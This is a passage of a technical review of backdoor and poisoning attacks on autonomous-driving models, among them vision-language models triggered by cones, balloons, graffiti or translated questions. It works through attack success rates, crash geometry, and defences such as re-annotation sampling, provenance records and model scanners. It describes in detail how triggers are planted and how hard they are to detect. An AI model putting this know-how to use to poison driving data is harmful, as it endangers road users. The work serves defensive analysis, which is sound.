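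The cone was the most effective trigger for braking in both models. The test was easy, though, because the same software drew the objects in the training and test pictures.

#### Real photographs

Ni and colleagues also tested the LLaVA model on photographs of real objects, some their own and some from the internet. With a traffic cone in view, it recommended sudden braking 70% of the time and sudden acceleration 65%, about 20 points less than on edited images. They report using 25 cone photographs, but 25 photographs can only give multiples of 4%, so neither 70% nor 65% is possible. The figures may be rounded, or the number of photographs may be wrong. With about 25 photographs, the true rate behind a measured 65% could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

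In the best-known result, the model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of 100 photographs of a pedestrian holding a red balloon. The 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 96% if the photographs are independent. The football trigger also reached 92% for both actions, but on only 25 photographs. All these tests scored the model's advice on single photographs, without a planner or a moving car.

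The study's introduction pairs the 92% with a false activation rate of 0.3%, but the two figures come from different images. The 0.3% was measured on unedited nuScenes images. For the same trigger and action, the main results give a false activation rate of 1.1% and a success rate of 89.5% on edited images. The 0.3% comes from a later comparison, where the success rate on edited images is 83.3%.

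Either rate is high for a driving decision. If a car queried the model once a second, a 0.3% rate would produce about 11 false recommendations an hour, and 1.1% would produce about 40. The zeros in the table don't rule out a similar problem, because no false activations in 1,000 images is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.3%. Some of the false braking may not come from the backdoor, because an untampered model might also recommend sudden braking in some of those scenes. The study doesn't report how often that happens.

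#### Crude versions and retraining

The backdoor stayed hidden on ordinary images only because the attacker prepared the training data carefully. When the researchers put the same fixed sentence into every tampered answer, the model gave the attacker's advice on 35% to 83% of ordinary images. When they left out the clean examples, it did so on 96% to 100%. Ordinary testing would reveal either of these attacks.

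Two standard tests of questions about images would not reveal the careful version of the backdoor, since the backdoored LLaVA models scored within half a point of the untampered one. The tests are also not about driving, so they would be a poor basis for accepting a driving model.

Further training on clean data worked well against the football trigger. With 3,000 clean images from the cars' rear cameras, the success rate fell to about zero, and smaller sets removed less of the effect. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical for a company that relies on outside models, because it takes almost as much effort as adapting a model. That seems too pessimistic, since a company adapting a general model to its own cars has to do that training anyway, and 3,000 images is a small set by industry standards. The evidence for this defense is limited, however, because they tested one trigger on one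 model, with an attack that they had not designed to survive retraining.

### Graffiti and a translated question

An attacker can also hide part of the trigger in the question. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes GLA, an attack that uses an image generator to add graffiti to walls in street scenes and translates the accompanying question from English into another language, such as Chinese. The attack targets two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, and succeeds when the answer contains the attacker's preset output. The table averages results over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

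| Trigger used in training and testing | DriveVLM-Base | DriveVLM-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti alone | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Translated question alone | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The translated question accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On the larger model, adding graffiti made the attack slightly less successful. The car's own software normally writes the question, so someone at the roadside controls only the graffiti, and the 90% result is little evidence of what a painted wall could do. Graffiti alone succeeded at most 65% of the time, on the smaller model with 10% of the data poisoned, and only 20% of the time on the larger model with the same share poisoned.

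Each row comes from separately trained models, so the results don't show whether a model trained on both parts would respond to just one of them. If it responded to the language alone, a developer who tested it in Chinese would find the backdoor almost immediately.

The test was probably small. Every success rate at a single poisoning rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 triggered questions. Several of the false activation rates match one to four errors in 180 to 195 clean questions. If there were that many clean questions, the 0% false activation reported for the larger model is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

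Wang, Liang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improved the model's performance on clean inputs. On the larger model, one score for overlap between the model's wording and a reference answer rose from 57.1 to an average of 63.6 across the three poisoning rates. But it ranged from 58.7 to 67.2, and two other text scores fell slightly, which looks more like variation between training runs than a benefit. Even so, a developer could not rely on worse answers as a warning of the backdoor.

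Graffiti's weakness as a trigger has been attributed to the image-processing part of the model, which was frozen during training and tends to ignore local texture. LLaVA's image-processing part was also frozen in BadVLMDriver, yet cones and balloons worked as triggers. This is probably because the frozen part already recognises a cone as a kind of object, so training only has to connect that concept to an action. A pattern with no settled meaning is harder for the later layers to use. If this is right, ordinary objects are natural triggers for these models, but the backdoor will also respond to almost any cone, wherever it is.

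#### Reflections that lengthen the answer

A trigger can also delay the decision without changing it. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added faint reflections of people, vehicles and birds to 10% of training images and put long, irrelevant text in front of the correct answers. The backdoored models produced this text in 0% to 46% of triggered cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the text.

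In one setting, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. At 50 words a second, the extra 52 words would take about a second to write, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. But the normal 177-word answer would already take three and a half seconds, so a car that waited for complete answers would be unsafe even without an attacker.

### A rider missing from the predicted future

A backdoor can change a driving decision without involving language. *BadDreamer* does this by erasing a delivery rider in yellow from a model's predicted video. Each training clip has four frames that the model observes and four that it must predict. The attacker inserts the rider into the first four and leaves the other four unchanged. The annotations remain correct, and the only visible clue is that the rider vanishes between the fourth and fifth frames.

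The attack succeeded from prediction to planned path on 86.2% of test clips with a rider in yellow, but the untampered system also failed on 12.5% of the same clips, losing the rider from the predicted video and planning to keep going. The rate for a rider in blue was 24.6%, and about half of that would be ordinary error if the untampered system does as badly with a blue rider as with a yellow one. When the test included clips with the rider in only some of the four observed frames, the rate for the yellow rider fell to 64.8%.

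All but one of the rates in the main test correspond to a whole number of clips out of 80, which suggests about 80 test clips. With 80 clips, a measured rate of 86.2% is consistent with a true rate between 77% and 92%.

The experiment was open-loop and did not measure collisions. A plan counted as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have slowed down or yielded. In a closed-loop simulation, the car would get new frames as it approached and might recover. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the trigger is also the obstacle. Unlike a cone that the car drives past, the rider stays in view until one of them gets out of the way.

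### Models that output actions

No published study from 2026 appears to test a sign or cone as the trigger in a driving model that outputs actions directly. The closest evidence comes from robots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes GoBA, an attack in which an ordinary physical object makes a robot pursue the attacker's goal. The attacker only has to tamper with training data and later put the object in view.

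*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that when little of the data is poisoned, it is difficult for backdoor attacks on driving models that use language to make the model reliably complete the attacker's goal. Its own attack needs 1% of the data to be poisoned, along with a specially designed three-dimensional object and control over how the model is adapted. *BADControl* shows that patches on the road or a particular driving manoeuvre can trigger backdoors in low-level vehicle controllers, which carry out the planned movement.

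These results make a cone backdoor in a driving model plausible but are weak evidence of how often it would succeed, because a robot usually sees the object up close, while a car has to react to one that first appears as only a few pixels in the distance.

### Cones that no attacker put there

An everyday trigger such as a traffic cone is convenient for the attacker because anyone can buy one and it doesn't look suspicious on a road. But because such objects are common, they will also set off the backdoor in places the attacker has never been. If 10,000 cars had the acceleration backdoor and each passed one set of roadworks a day, the 65% rate measured on photographs would mean about 6,500 recommendations to accelerate suddenly on the first day, many of them near people working on the road. Some cars would not act on the recommendation, but the developer would probably hear about the rest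 very quickly.

A developer could find this backdoor before release with very little testing. If it triggers in 65% of cone scenes, independently, the chance that it fails to trigger in all of five different scenes is $0.35^5$, about 0.5%. A braking backdoor is harder to spot, because braking near cones can look like caution. Drivers might complain about unnecessary stops for months before anyone suspected the training data.

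How rare a trigger is depends on where the car drives. A delivery rider in yellow may be rare in some countries, but in Chinese cities the riders of Meituan, one of the largest delivery companies, wear yellow. A car with the *BadDreamer* backdoor could encounter its trigger many times a day there.

An attacker can make the trigger more specific, as Han and colleagues did for lane models by requiring one upright cone and one fallen one. Training on near misses also helps. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was two cars passing at once, but the driving agent also responded when only one car passed. The researchers fixed this by adding examples of similar traffic with the correct action. Ni and colleagues' clean examples only teach the model to behave normally when there is no cone, not when there is an ordinary one.

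A more specific trigger is also easier to disrupt. A single cone doesn't need careful placement, but a particular arrangement of cones may fail if the wind moves one or a van blocks the view.

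## From a wrong reading to a crash

A backdoor causes a crash only if the model's wrong output gets through the rest of the driving software and lasts long enough to change how the car moves. Most experiments on road triggers stop at the model's output. A few researchers have put backdoored models in simulated cars, and others have traced the effects of adversarial stickers and road markings through complete driving systems. The adversarial studies don't involve tampered training, but they are useful evidence about the later stages because a tracker or steering controller receives the same wrong reading whatever caused it.

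### Backdoored cars in simulators

In 2018, researchers planted a backdoor in a small network that steers a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The trigger was a billboard with a particular image on it, placed at several points beside the road. They retrained the network to turn slightly right whenever the billboard was in view. The squared error in its steering was 0.018 on ordinary frames, the same as before the tampering, and 0.393 with the billboard in view. The car drove off the track when the billboards were present and stayed on it otherwise. The attack took under two hours of computing.

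The network's output controlled the steering directly, so no map, tracker or separate controller could correct it. The researchers show example runs but do not count how often the car left the track.

*BADControl* instead tampers with the low-level vehicle controller, which engineers tune on recorded driving data. The attacker alters the data so that the controller amplifies movements at one frequency. In the cruise-control test, the trigger was a car ahead that sped up and slowed down in a fixed rhythm. The test car crashed every time with the backdoor and never without it. In the lane-keeping test, patches on the road disturbed the lane reading, and 62% of the car ended up in the opposing lane. That figure measures how far the car strayed, not how often it would do so. Controllers normally smooth out brief errors in a lane reading, so a car with this backdoor would also lose some of its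 protection against a lane trigger.

Attackers also have to bring the trigger about while the car is moving. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, studied this for a trigger that consists of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front, which the attacker drives, and the gap between them. The backdoor makes the car accelerate when

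$$v_{\text{lead}}\,t + d \leq v_{\text{car}}\,t + a t^2$$

where $d$ is the gap, $t$ is 1 second and $a$ is 0.5 m/s². Under this condition, a car that accelerates will hit the vehicle in front within about a second.

The researchers worked backwards from the trigger condition to find the situations from which the attacker could reach it in a given time. In a traffic simulator, the attacker reached it from over 99% of 1,000 such situations. This confirms that the calculation is accurate, but it does not measure how much ordinary traffic is vulnerable, because the calculation had picked out every situation tested. In one run, the car was travelling at about 4 m/s, 2.2 metres behind a vehicle doing 2 m/s, when the backdoor activated. It crashed about a second later. Gentle braking, at 0.9 m/s², would have prevented the collision.

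*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* also uses other vehicles' movements as the trigger, and its simulated driving agent receives no camera images. Neither study therefore shows how a car would respond to a sticker or a cone.

*Bait and Switch* (2020) describes an attack that uses a roadside object without touching the training data. The target is a traffic-light classifier that a developer is retraining for a new town. During the training drives, the attacker puts billboards near the lights and shows images that match each light's colour. A human annotator labels every light correctly, but the classifier learns to use the billboard as evidence too. After the cars are deployed, the attacker changes the order of the images. Honest annotation usually protects against staged scenes, but it fails here because the images match the lights until the attacker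 changes them. The attacker would need to keep billboards synchronized with many traffic lights throughout the training drives.

None of these simulations includes a sticker on a sign or cones beside a lane line. The closest evidence comes from physical tests, in which Han and colleagues' ground vehicle turned into trees and the small robot left its model road. Researchers already have the tools for a better test. *AD²* (2026) runs existing attacks against Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models for the CARLA simulator, and records the car's distance from the lane centre 20 times per simulated second. The same measurements would work for a backdoored model.

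### How far a shifted lane line moves a car

Until someone runs that test, simple geometry gives a rough idea of the effect. The BadLANE and DBALD attacks both train lane models to shift every line sideways by 60 pixels. The size of that shift on the road is

$$X = \frac{s D}{f}$$

where $s$ is the shift in pixels, $D$ is the distance ahead and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60-pixel shift is 0.6 metres at 10 metres ahead and 1.2 metres at 20 metres. The error grows in proportion to distance, so it amounts to a heading error of about 3.4 degrees.

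Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) turns 3.4 degrees to follow the false lane and never corrects its course. It moves sideways at 0.6 m/s. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 1.3 seconds, after travelling about 13 metres. A faster car reaches the line sooner but travels the same distance, so the trigger has to keep working over that stretch of road.

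A lane-keeping system corrects its course because it takes a new picture many times a second. As the car drifts, the real lines move across the image in the opposite direction, until the false lane looks centred and the car stops drifting. If the controller aims for the lane centre at a distance $L$ ahead, the drift ends $0.06L$ from the true centre. The times below assume that the car always steers along an arc towards its aiming point.

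| How the car steers | Final distance from lane centre | Time to reach the line |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 3.4° and never corrects | Keeps growing | 1.3 s |
| Aims 20 m ahead | 1.2 m | 2.6 s |
| Aims 10 m ahead | 0.6 m | Never |

The same 60-pixel error can therefore push one car out of its lane and leave another off-centre but inside it.

The trigger also has to stay in view. If a pair of cones affects the model only while they are between 20 and 5 metres away, the false lane lasts 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds at this speed. The car that never corrects would barely cross the line. The car that aims 20 metres ahead would drift at most about 0.55 metres, then return to the centre.

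These estimates assume a straight, flat road, a camera that points straight ahead, and a model that shifts both lines by exactly 60 pixels in every frame. They ignore steering delay and any smoothing between frames, both of which would slow the drift. On local roads, where the lanes are narrower, Sato, Chen and their co-authors use a margin of 0.285 metres, which the uncorrected car would cross in about half a second.

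### False lane lines in real driving software

Complete driving systems also limit how quickly an error can steer the car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tests adversarial road patches against OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system. On the cars used in the paper, OpenPilot can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between camera frames. At 45 mph, even a wildly wrong lane reading in a single frame would therefore move the car only about 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame.

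The patches worked because they misled the model in frame after frame. Across 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, in 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

In the part of the study most relevant to backdoors, the researchers installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry. Instead of using a patch, they fed the software a recorded sequence of false lane lines at the point where it receives the lane model's output. A backdoor that produced the same lines would give the later stages the same input. At about 45 km/h, the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 runs with the false lines and in none of the 10 runs without them.

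The car's other safety features did not prevent the collisions:

- The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relies on the same lane detection as the steering.
- The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues think this is because Toyota's system acts only when a collision is extremely likely.

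A real vehicle might have set off the brakes more reliably, since cardboard reflects radar weakly. The researchers had also optimised the false lines to move the car quickly, and a backdoored model might produce a less effective sequence of lines.

#### The Tesla test and later work

Tencent's Keen Security Lab had already misled a production car. Sato and colleagues date the lab's first report to 2019. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a fuller account by Jing, Tang and colleagues, describes the work on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The researchers extracted the camera image and the lane output from the car's computer, then searched for small markings that would make the software detect a lane where there was none. The markings that worked best were long and narrow. One sticker was 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long.

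For the road test, Jing and colleagues put stickers at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop. With automatic steering on and nobody touching the controls, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at an average speed above 40 km/h. The test covered every step from a mark on the road to the movement of a production car. But the stickers did not have to compete with real lane lines, whereas a lane backdoor usually has to override painted lines that the camera can see. The researchers do not say how many runs they made, and the test used 2018 software.

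*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) shows the same weakness in OpenPilot. The attack uses objects on private land to cast shadows on the road, with bright gaps that lane models mistake for markings. In the CARLA simulator, up to 100% of runs ended in a violation such as leaving the road or entering the oncoming lane. A real car running OpenPilot on a Comma 3X also left its lane.

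### When a hidden stop sign becomes a missed stop

The best evidence on stop signs is less alarming. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested printed stop signs from three earlier attacks that hide the sign from a detector. They filmed each sign at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often the detectors missed it in each of nine distance bands. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and OpenPilot's speed control, and it made 10 runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

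The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but the car committed no stop-sign violations in 30 runs. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

The tracker explains much of this result. With Apollo's settings, it starts to follow a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with independent probability $p$, the chance of missing it in six given frames is $p^6$, which is 12% for $p$ = 70%, 53% for 90% and 89% for 98%.

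Distance also matters. One of the attacks worked well on distant signs, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so it detected the sign in time to stop.

#### A worked braking example

A car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so an attack has to make the tracker drop the sign before the car gets that close. At 20 frames a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds, so the sticker must start to work $0.3v$ farther away. The table uses the two braking rates that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, 6.0 m/s² for hard braking and 3.4 m/s² for ordinary braking.

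| Speed | Hard braking distance | Sticker must work from | Ordinary braking distance | Sticker must work from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 14 m | 18 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 19 m | 26 m | 30 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 25 m | 36 m | 41 m |

With the same assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 7.6 cm Post-it note is 4 pixels wide at 19 metres and 2.5 pixels wide at 30 metres. A backdoor that needs a clear view of the note would activate too late to prevent a car travelling at 30 mph from braking normally. Yuan and colleagues' ultraviolet trigger, which became much less effective beyond 20 metres, would activate just in time only if the car braked at the last moment.

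The calculation assumes that the sign stands at the stop line, the road is flat and dry, the sticker hides the sign in every frame once it starts to work, the brakes respond at once, and the car finishes stopping once it has begun. A car that releases the brakes when its tracker drops the sign could still run through the junction, so sign memory, which Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars in 2024, matters here too. If a backdoor changes the sign's class instead of hiding it, the tracker still has an object to follow, and the outcome depends on which label the system keeps.

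Adversarial patches can show the opposite pattern, because some hide distant signs best. At 35 mph, one such attack caused no violations when the simulated car could brake hard. With ordinary braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Autoware, another open-source driving system, drops a sign after five missed detections.

#### A small change in the average

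The 2023 study also shows that an attack's average success rate is a poor guide to whether a car will stop. The researchers redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that decide this. Against the YOLOv5 detector, the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 35 mph, the car had stopped in all 10 runs before the redesign and ran the sign in all 10 after it. At 25 mph, it still stopped in every run, because the attack hid the sign in only about 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres away. After a further change that strengthened the attack at close range, the car ran the sign in one run out of 10.

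The sign backdoor studies do not report success rates for the stretch of road just before the braking point, although Doan and colleagues' footage covers those distances.

Tests on real cars have also given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. The broader commercial tests in 2024 found that such attacks did not generalise across vehicles and sign types.

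### What can interrupt the chain

#### Steering rules and maps

Driving software often checks a model's output before acting on it. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, put adversarial patches in front of three open-source driving agents in CARLA without changing the agents' code. Some patches made the model's output wrong without making the car drive wrongly. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, predict a series of points for the car to drive through. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, the software steers towards the target instead.

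Patches that made the car stop often worked on several driving agents, while patches that made it swerve needed more tailoring to each agent. A backdoor that makes a car read a speed limit sign as a stop sign may therefore cause braking more easily than a lane-marking backdoor changes the steering.

A GPS rule would probably miss a small error. The 3.4-degree shift in the lane example could stay below a threshold meant for large deviations, and ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by more than the car's 0.8-metre margin. Stricter rules also cause problems. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS rules led to driving errors with no attacker present.

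A detailed map of the lane lines would be a better check, but the car must locate itself very precisely to use one. Sato and colleagues warn that errors in position, or ordinary mistakes by the lane model, would also cause mismatches and false alarms. They wrote in 2020 that Level 2 systems on sale generally did not use such maps, and that Tesla had rejected them as impossible to scale. A map for checking stop signs can be much less precise, because it only has to record which junctions have them.

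#### Lidar and other traffic

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can also detect lane paint because paint reflects more light than asphalt. It gives the car a second reading that a backdoor in the camera model cannot alter, but it cannot easily read the face of a sign. According to Sato and colleagues, lidar was common on robotaxis in 2020 but rare on Level 2 cars, partly because a suitable unit cost at least $4,000.

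Other traffic can hide an error or make it worse. A car following another vehicle to a stop sign will usually stop behind it, even if its model misreads the sign. A car that drifts out of its lane is in more danger when the next lane is busy. Sato and colleagues tested only free-flowing traffic, with the car at least five seconds behind the vehicle in front.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs, because signs blow over and some junctions lack the signs they should have. A car that watches for crossing traffic could therefore miss a sign without crashing. This argument is about what designers will have to build, and it applies best to cars that drive themselves, because many Level 2 systems leave crossing traffic to the driver.

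#### The supervising driver

An average driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. In the lane example, the uncorrected car reaches the line in about half that time. The car that aims 20 metres ahead takes 2.6 seconds, so an average driver would react just as it reached the line. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the drift sooner.

A missed stop sign is harder to catch, because nothing unusual happens until the car fails to slow down. At 30 mph, ordinary braking would start 26 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the car is 15 metres from the line less than a second later, and hard braking would only just stop it in time. A driver with a 2.5-second reaction time would have to start reacting about 48 metres from the line, roughly 22 metres before the car would normally begin to brake.

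## Screening training data and models for road triggers

A developer can check for a backdoor when the data arrives, before training and in the finished model, and a buyer can check again on delivery. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single safeguard is enough. This is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on finding backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the system runs and continuous monitoring.

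### Provenance records

A provenance record holds the source of each image, the name of its annotator and a hash of the file and its annotation at every handover. Keeping the record takes little effort if the developer starts it with the first delivery, but reconstructing it later is very hard. Developers can use the hashes to detect any later change to an image or its annotation, but not tampering by an annotator or supplier before they handed the data over.

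The record becomes more useful once another check finds a problem. If a reviewer finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit", they can use the record to decide whose work to re-examine in full and whose to leave alone.

### Annotating a sample twice

A second annotator, ideally at a different firm, annotates a random sample without seeing the original answers. Someone at the same firm might follow the same faulty instructions and repeat the error. If a share $p$ of the images is poisoned and the second annotator always exposes a poisoned one, a sample of $n$ images misses them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

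$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which gives 299 images at a poisoning rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. At two minutes an image, that is about 10 hours of work or 100.

These sample sizes work for a dataset of any size if an attacker has to poison a fixed share of it, but the sample has to grow with the dataset if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned images.

| Poisoned images | Sample needed from 3,626 images (TuSimple) | From 100,000 | From 1 million |
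|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 13,900 | 139,000 |
| 100 | 106 | 2,950 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 298 | 2,990 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 poisoned images, the developer has to re-annotate about 14% of the dataset, whatever its size. Provenance records can reduce the work. Suppose 100 annotators handled 10,000 images each and one of them poisoned 500. A random sample would need about 5,990 images for the same chance. If only ten of the annotators were outside contractors and the developer trusted the rest, checking 59 images from each contractor, 590 in all, would be enough.

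Honest annotation errors make poisoned images harder to identify. If 1% of ordinary annotations also fail the check, a sample of 3,000 images at a 0.1% poisoning rate contains about 30 honest errors and three poisoned images. A reviewer would probably need to see at least three similar cases to suspect a pattern, and a sample needs about 6,300 images to have a 95% chance of including three poisoned images.

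Comparing two annotators' labels catches attacks that change the annotation, even when the trigger looks natural. DBALD's generated mud blends into the road, but the annotated lane lines run 60 pixels to one side of the paint. The comparison misses clean-annotation attacks because both annotators give the same correct answer.

### Looking at images after resizing

A developer can expose the hidden road scenes of the clean-annotation lane attack by showing the second annotator each image as the network receives it, after the developer's own resizing code has run. On a sample, this adds almost nothing to the cost. The developer can also automatically compare each image with a shrunk and re-enlarged copy, which takes one computing pass over the whole dataset and no staff time. Neither check helps against other types of attack.

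Repairing the images worked less well. The researchers who built the two-cone attack tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. In their example, a 1,280-by-720 picture turned into a scene with the cones in it when resized to 320 by 180. The filtered picture still differed from the clean one, and the cones could still activate the backdoor. The attacker had probably altered most of the neighbours that the filter relied on, since resizing at this scale can use every pixel.

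The same researchers suggest randomly cropping or rotating images before resizing them, but did not test this. The idea is plausible because the hidden scene depends on exactly which pixels the resizing software combines, and a random crop changes which ones it combines.

### Rare objects that go with odd annotations

In a poisoned dataset, the trigger object is correlated with wrong annotations, and a developer can search for that correlation. An object detector lists the objects in each image, and a lane or sign model from another source flags annotations that differ from its predictions. The developer then checks whether these mismatches are unusually common in images that contain a particular type of object.

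The signal can be strong even with few images. Suppose the second model disagrees with 2% of annotations overall, and 20 images contain a fallen cone. By chance, it should disagree on fewer than one of those 20. The probability of five or more disagreements by chance is about 1 in 26,000, so a developer could test hundreds of object types without many false alarms.

The search takes computing time and some staff time to review the hits. It fails if the detector has no name for the trigger, as with a scatter of brown pixels. In clean-annotation attacks the answers look normal, so the developer would instead have to look for objects that nearly always appear with the same answer, such as a coloured square that appears only in frames where the driver accelerated.

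### Forgery detectors and vision-language models

Both tools inspect the image and ignore its annotation, and both did badly against DBALD. Liao and colleagues ran three image-forgery detectors on poisoned images from five attacks. The table shows results for the detector that flagged the most images.

| Attack | CULane images flagged | TuSimple images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 2.56% | 0.08% |
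| Fixed cones | 6.27% | 1.31% |
| BadLANE (scattered brown pixels) | 59.31% | 35.60% |
| DBALD (generated mud) | 2.72% | 0.23% |

The other two detectors flagged under 2% of DBALD's images. All three were more than 90% accurate on clean images, so they could have wrongly flagged up to 10% of those. A detector that flags 2.72% of poisoned images and, say, 5% of clean ones does not help find the poisoned ones.

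Even at the 59% detection rate for BadLANE, reviewers would check about 170 clean images for every poisoned one if the detector wrongly flags 10% of clean images and the attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the dataset.

Liao and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to find visual anomalies in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. A cone on a road is not an anomaly, so the low rates may be due more to the question than to the model. Asking the model to list every object beside the lane and comparing its lists with the annotations might work much better.

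### Scanning the finished model

Many scanners for trained models need the model to output a class. Neural Cleanse, for example, tests each class as the attacker's possible target. STRIP blends the incoming picture with clean pictures and checks whether the predicted class stays suspiciously constant. A lane model returns positions, so these methods have no class to test or monitor. Liao and colleagues used forgery detectors because they found no backdoor detector made for lane models.

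These scanners do apply to sign classifiers, but a developer should check how often they flag clean models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which includes the German sign benchmark in its tests, notes that the BTI-DBF scanner always reports a backdoor because it names whichever class the predictions favour most. The paper adds a threshold that requires this class to receive more than $1/K$ of the predictions, where $K$ is the number of classes. With the benchmark's 43 classes, the largest share exceeds 1/43 unless all the shares are equal, so as described, this threshold would still flag almost every sign model.

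#### Sign detectors

Sign detectors are harder to scan than classifiers because they return many boxes, each with a class. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), several studies have found that classifier defences weaken or fail when used unchanged on detectors.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, propose a scanner for detectors called DistScan. A detector first produces a large number of overlapping boxes, and a later step removes the duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on ordinary images without a trigger, counts how often each class appears among the raw boxes, and compares those shares with the class shares in the training data:

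$$D = \mathrm{JS}(\hat{B} \,\|\, \hat{R})$$

Here $\hat{B}$ is the model's distribution of classes, $\hat{R}$ is the training data's, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. A model with a large $D$ is suspect. The check needs a few hundred clean images and the training class counts, but not the model's weights.

On 288 detectors, DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy, about 27 points better than the best applicable alternative. That figure is probably optimistic for road signs because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models and trained on general photographs, not signs. They also kept only attacks that ruined nearly all detections in a triggered image, whereas a sticker that changes one stop sign may shift the class counts much less.

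The check also relies on accurate class counts. A supplier who planted the backdoor could provide false counts. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned annotations, the counts would include the false classes and might hide part of the shift.

### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI tested scanners on a much larger scale. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. The software ran without internet access on hidden models, so nobody could inspect them by hand. The early image rounds used synthetic traffic signs, but most of the image models were classifiers. Only 918 were object detectors and none was a lane model.

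Reese and colleagues report success with two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for reference. It was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

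False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A clean model can look backdoored if it was badly trained and often confuses two signs, or if it responds to an adversarial pattern. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data and that an attacker could exploit in the same way. These also need fixing in a car, so detecting them is useful even though nobody planted them.

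Accuracy measured on a half-and-half mix of clean and backdoored models doesn't show how many false alarms a scanner would raise on the market, where backdoors may be much rarer. Suppose a scanner is right 97% of the time on both clean and backdoored models, but only one model in 1,000 on the market has a backdoor. It would raise about 31 false alarms for every backdoored model it caught. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to reject the supplier.

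### Removing a backdoor from a sign detector

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards. A repair also usually lowers accuracy somewhat, even if the model had no backdoor.

The best results for signs came in May 2026. In their *BadDet+* study, Dunnett and colleagues had left out pruning and adversarial fine-tuning because neither transfers directly from classifiers to detectors. Four months later the same group published a version made for detectors: Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, assume that the defender has only the suspect model and a small set of clean images. The method repeats two steps:

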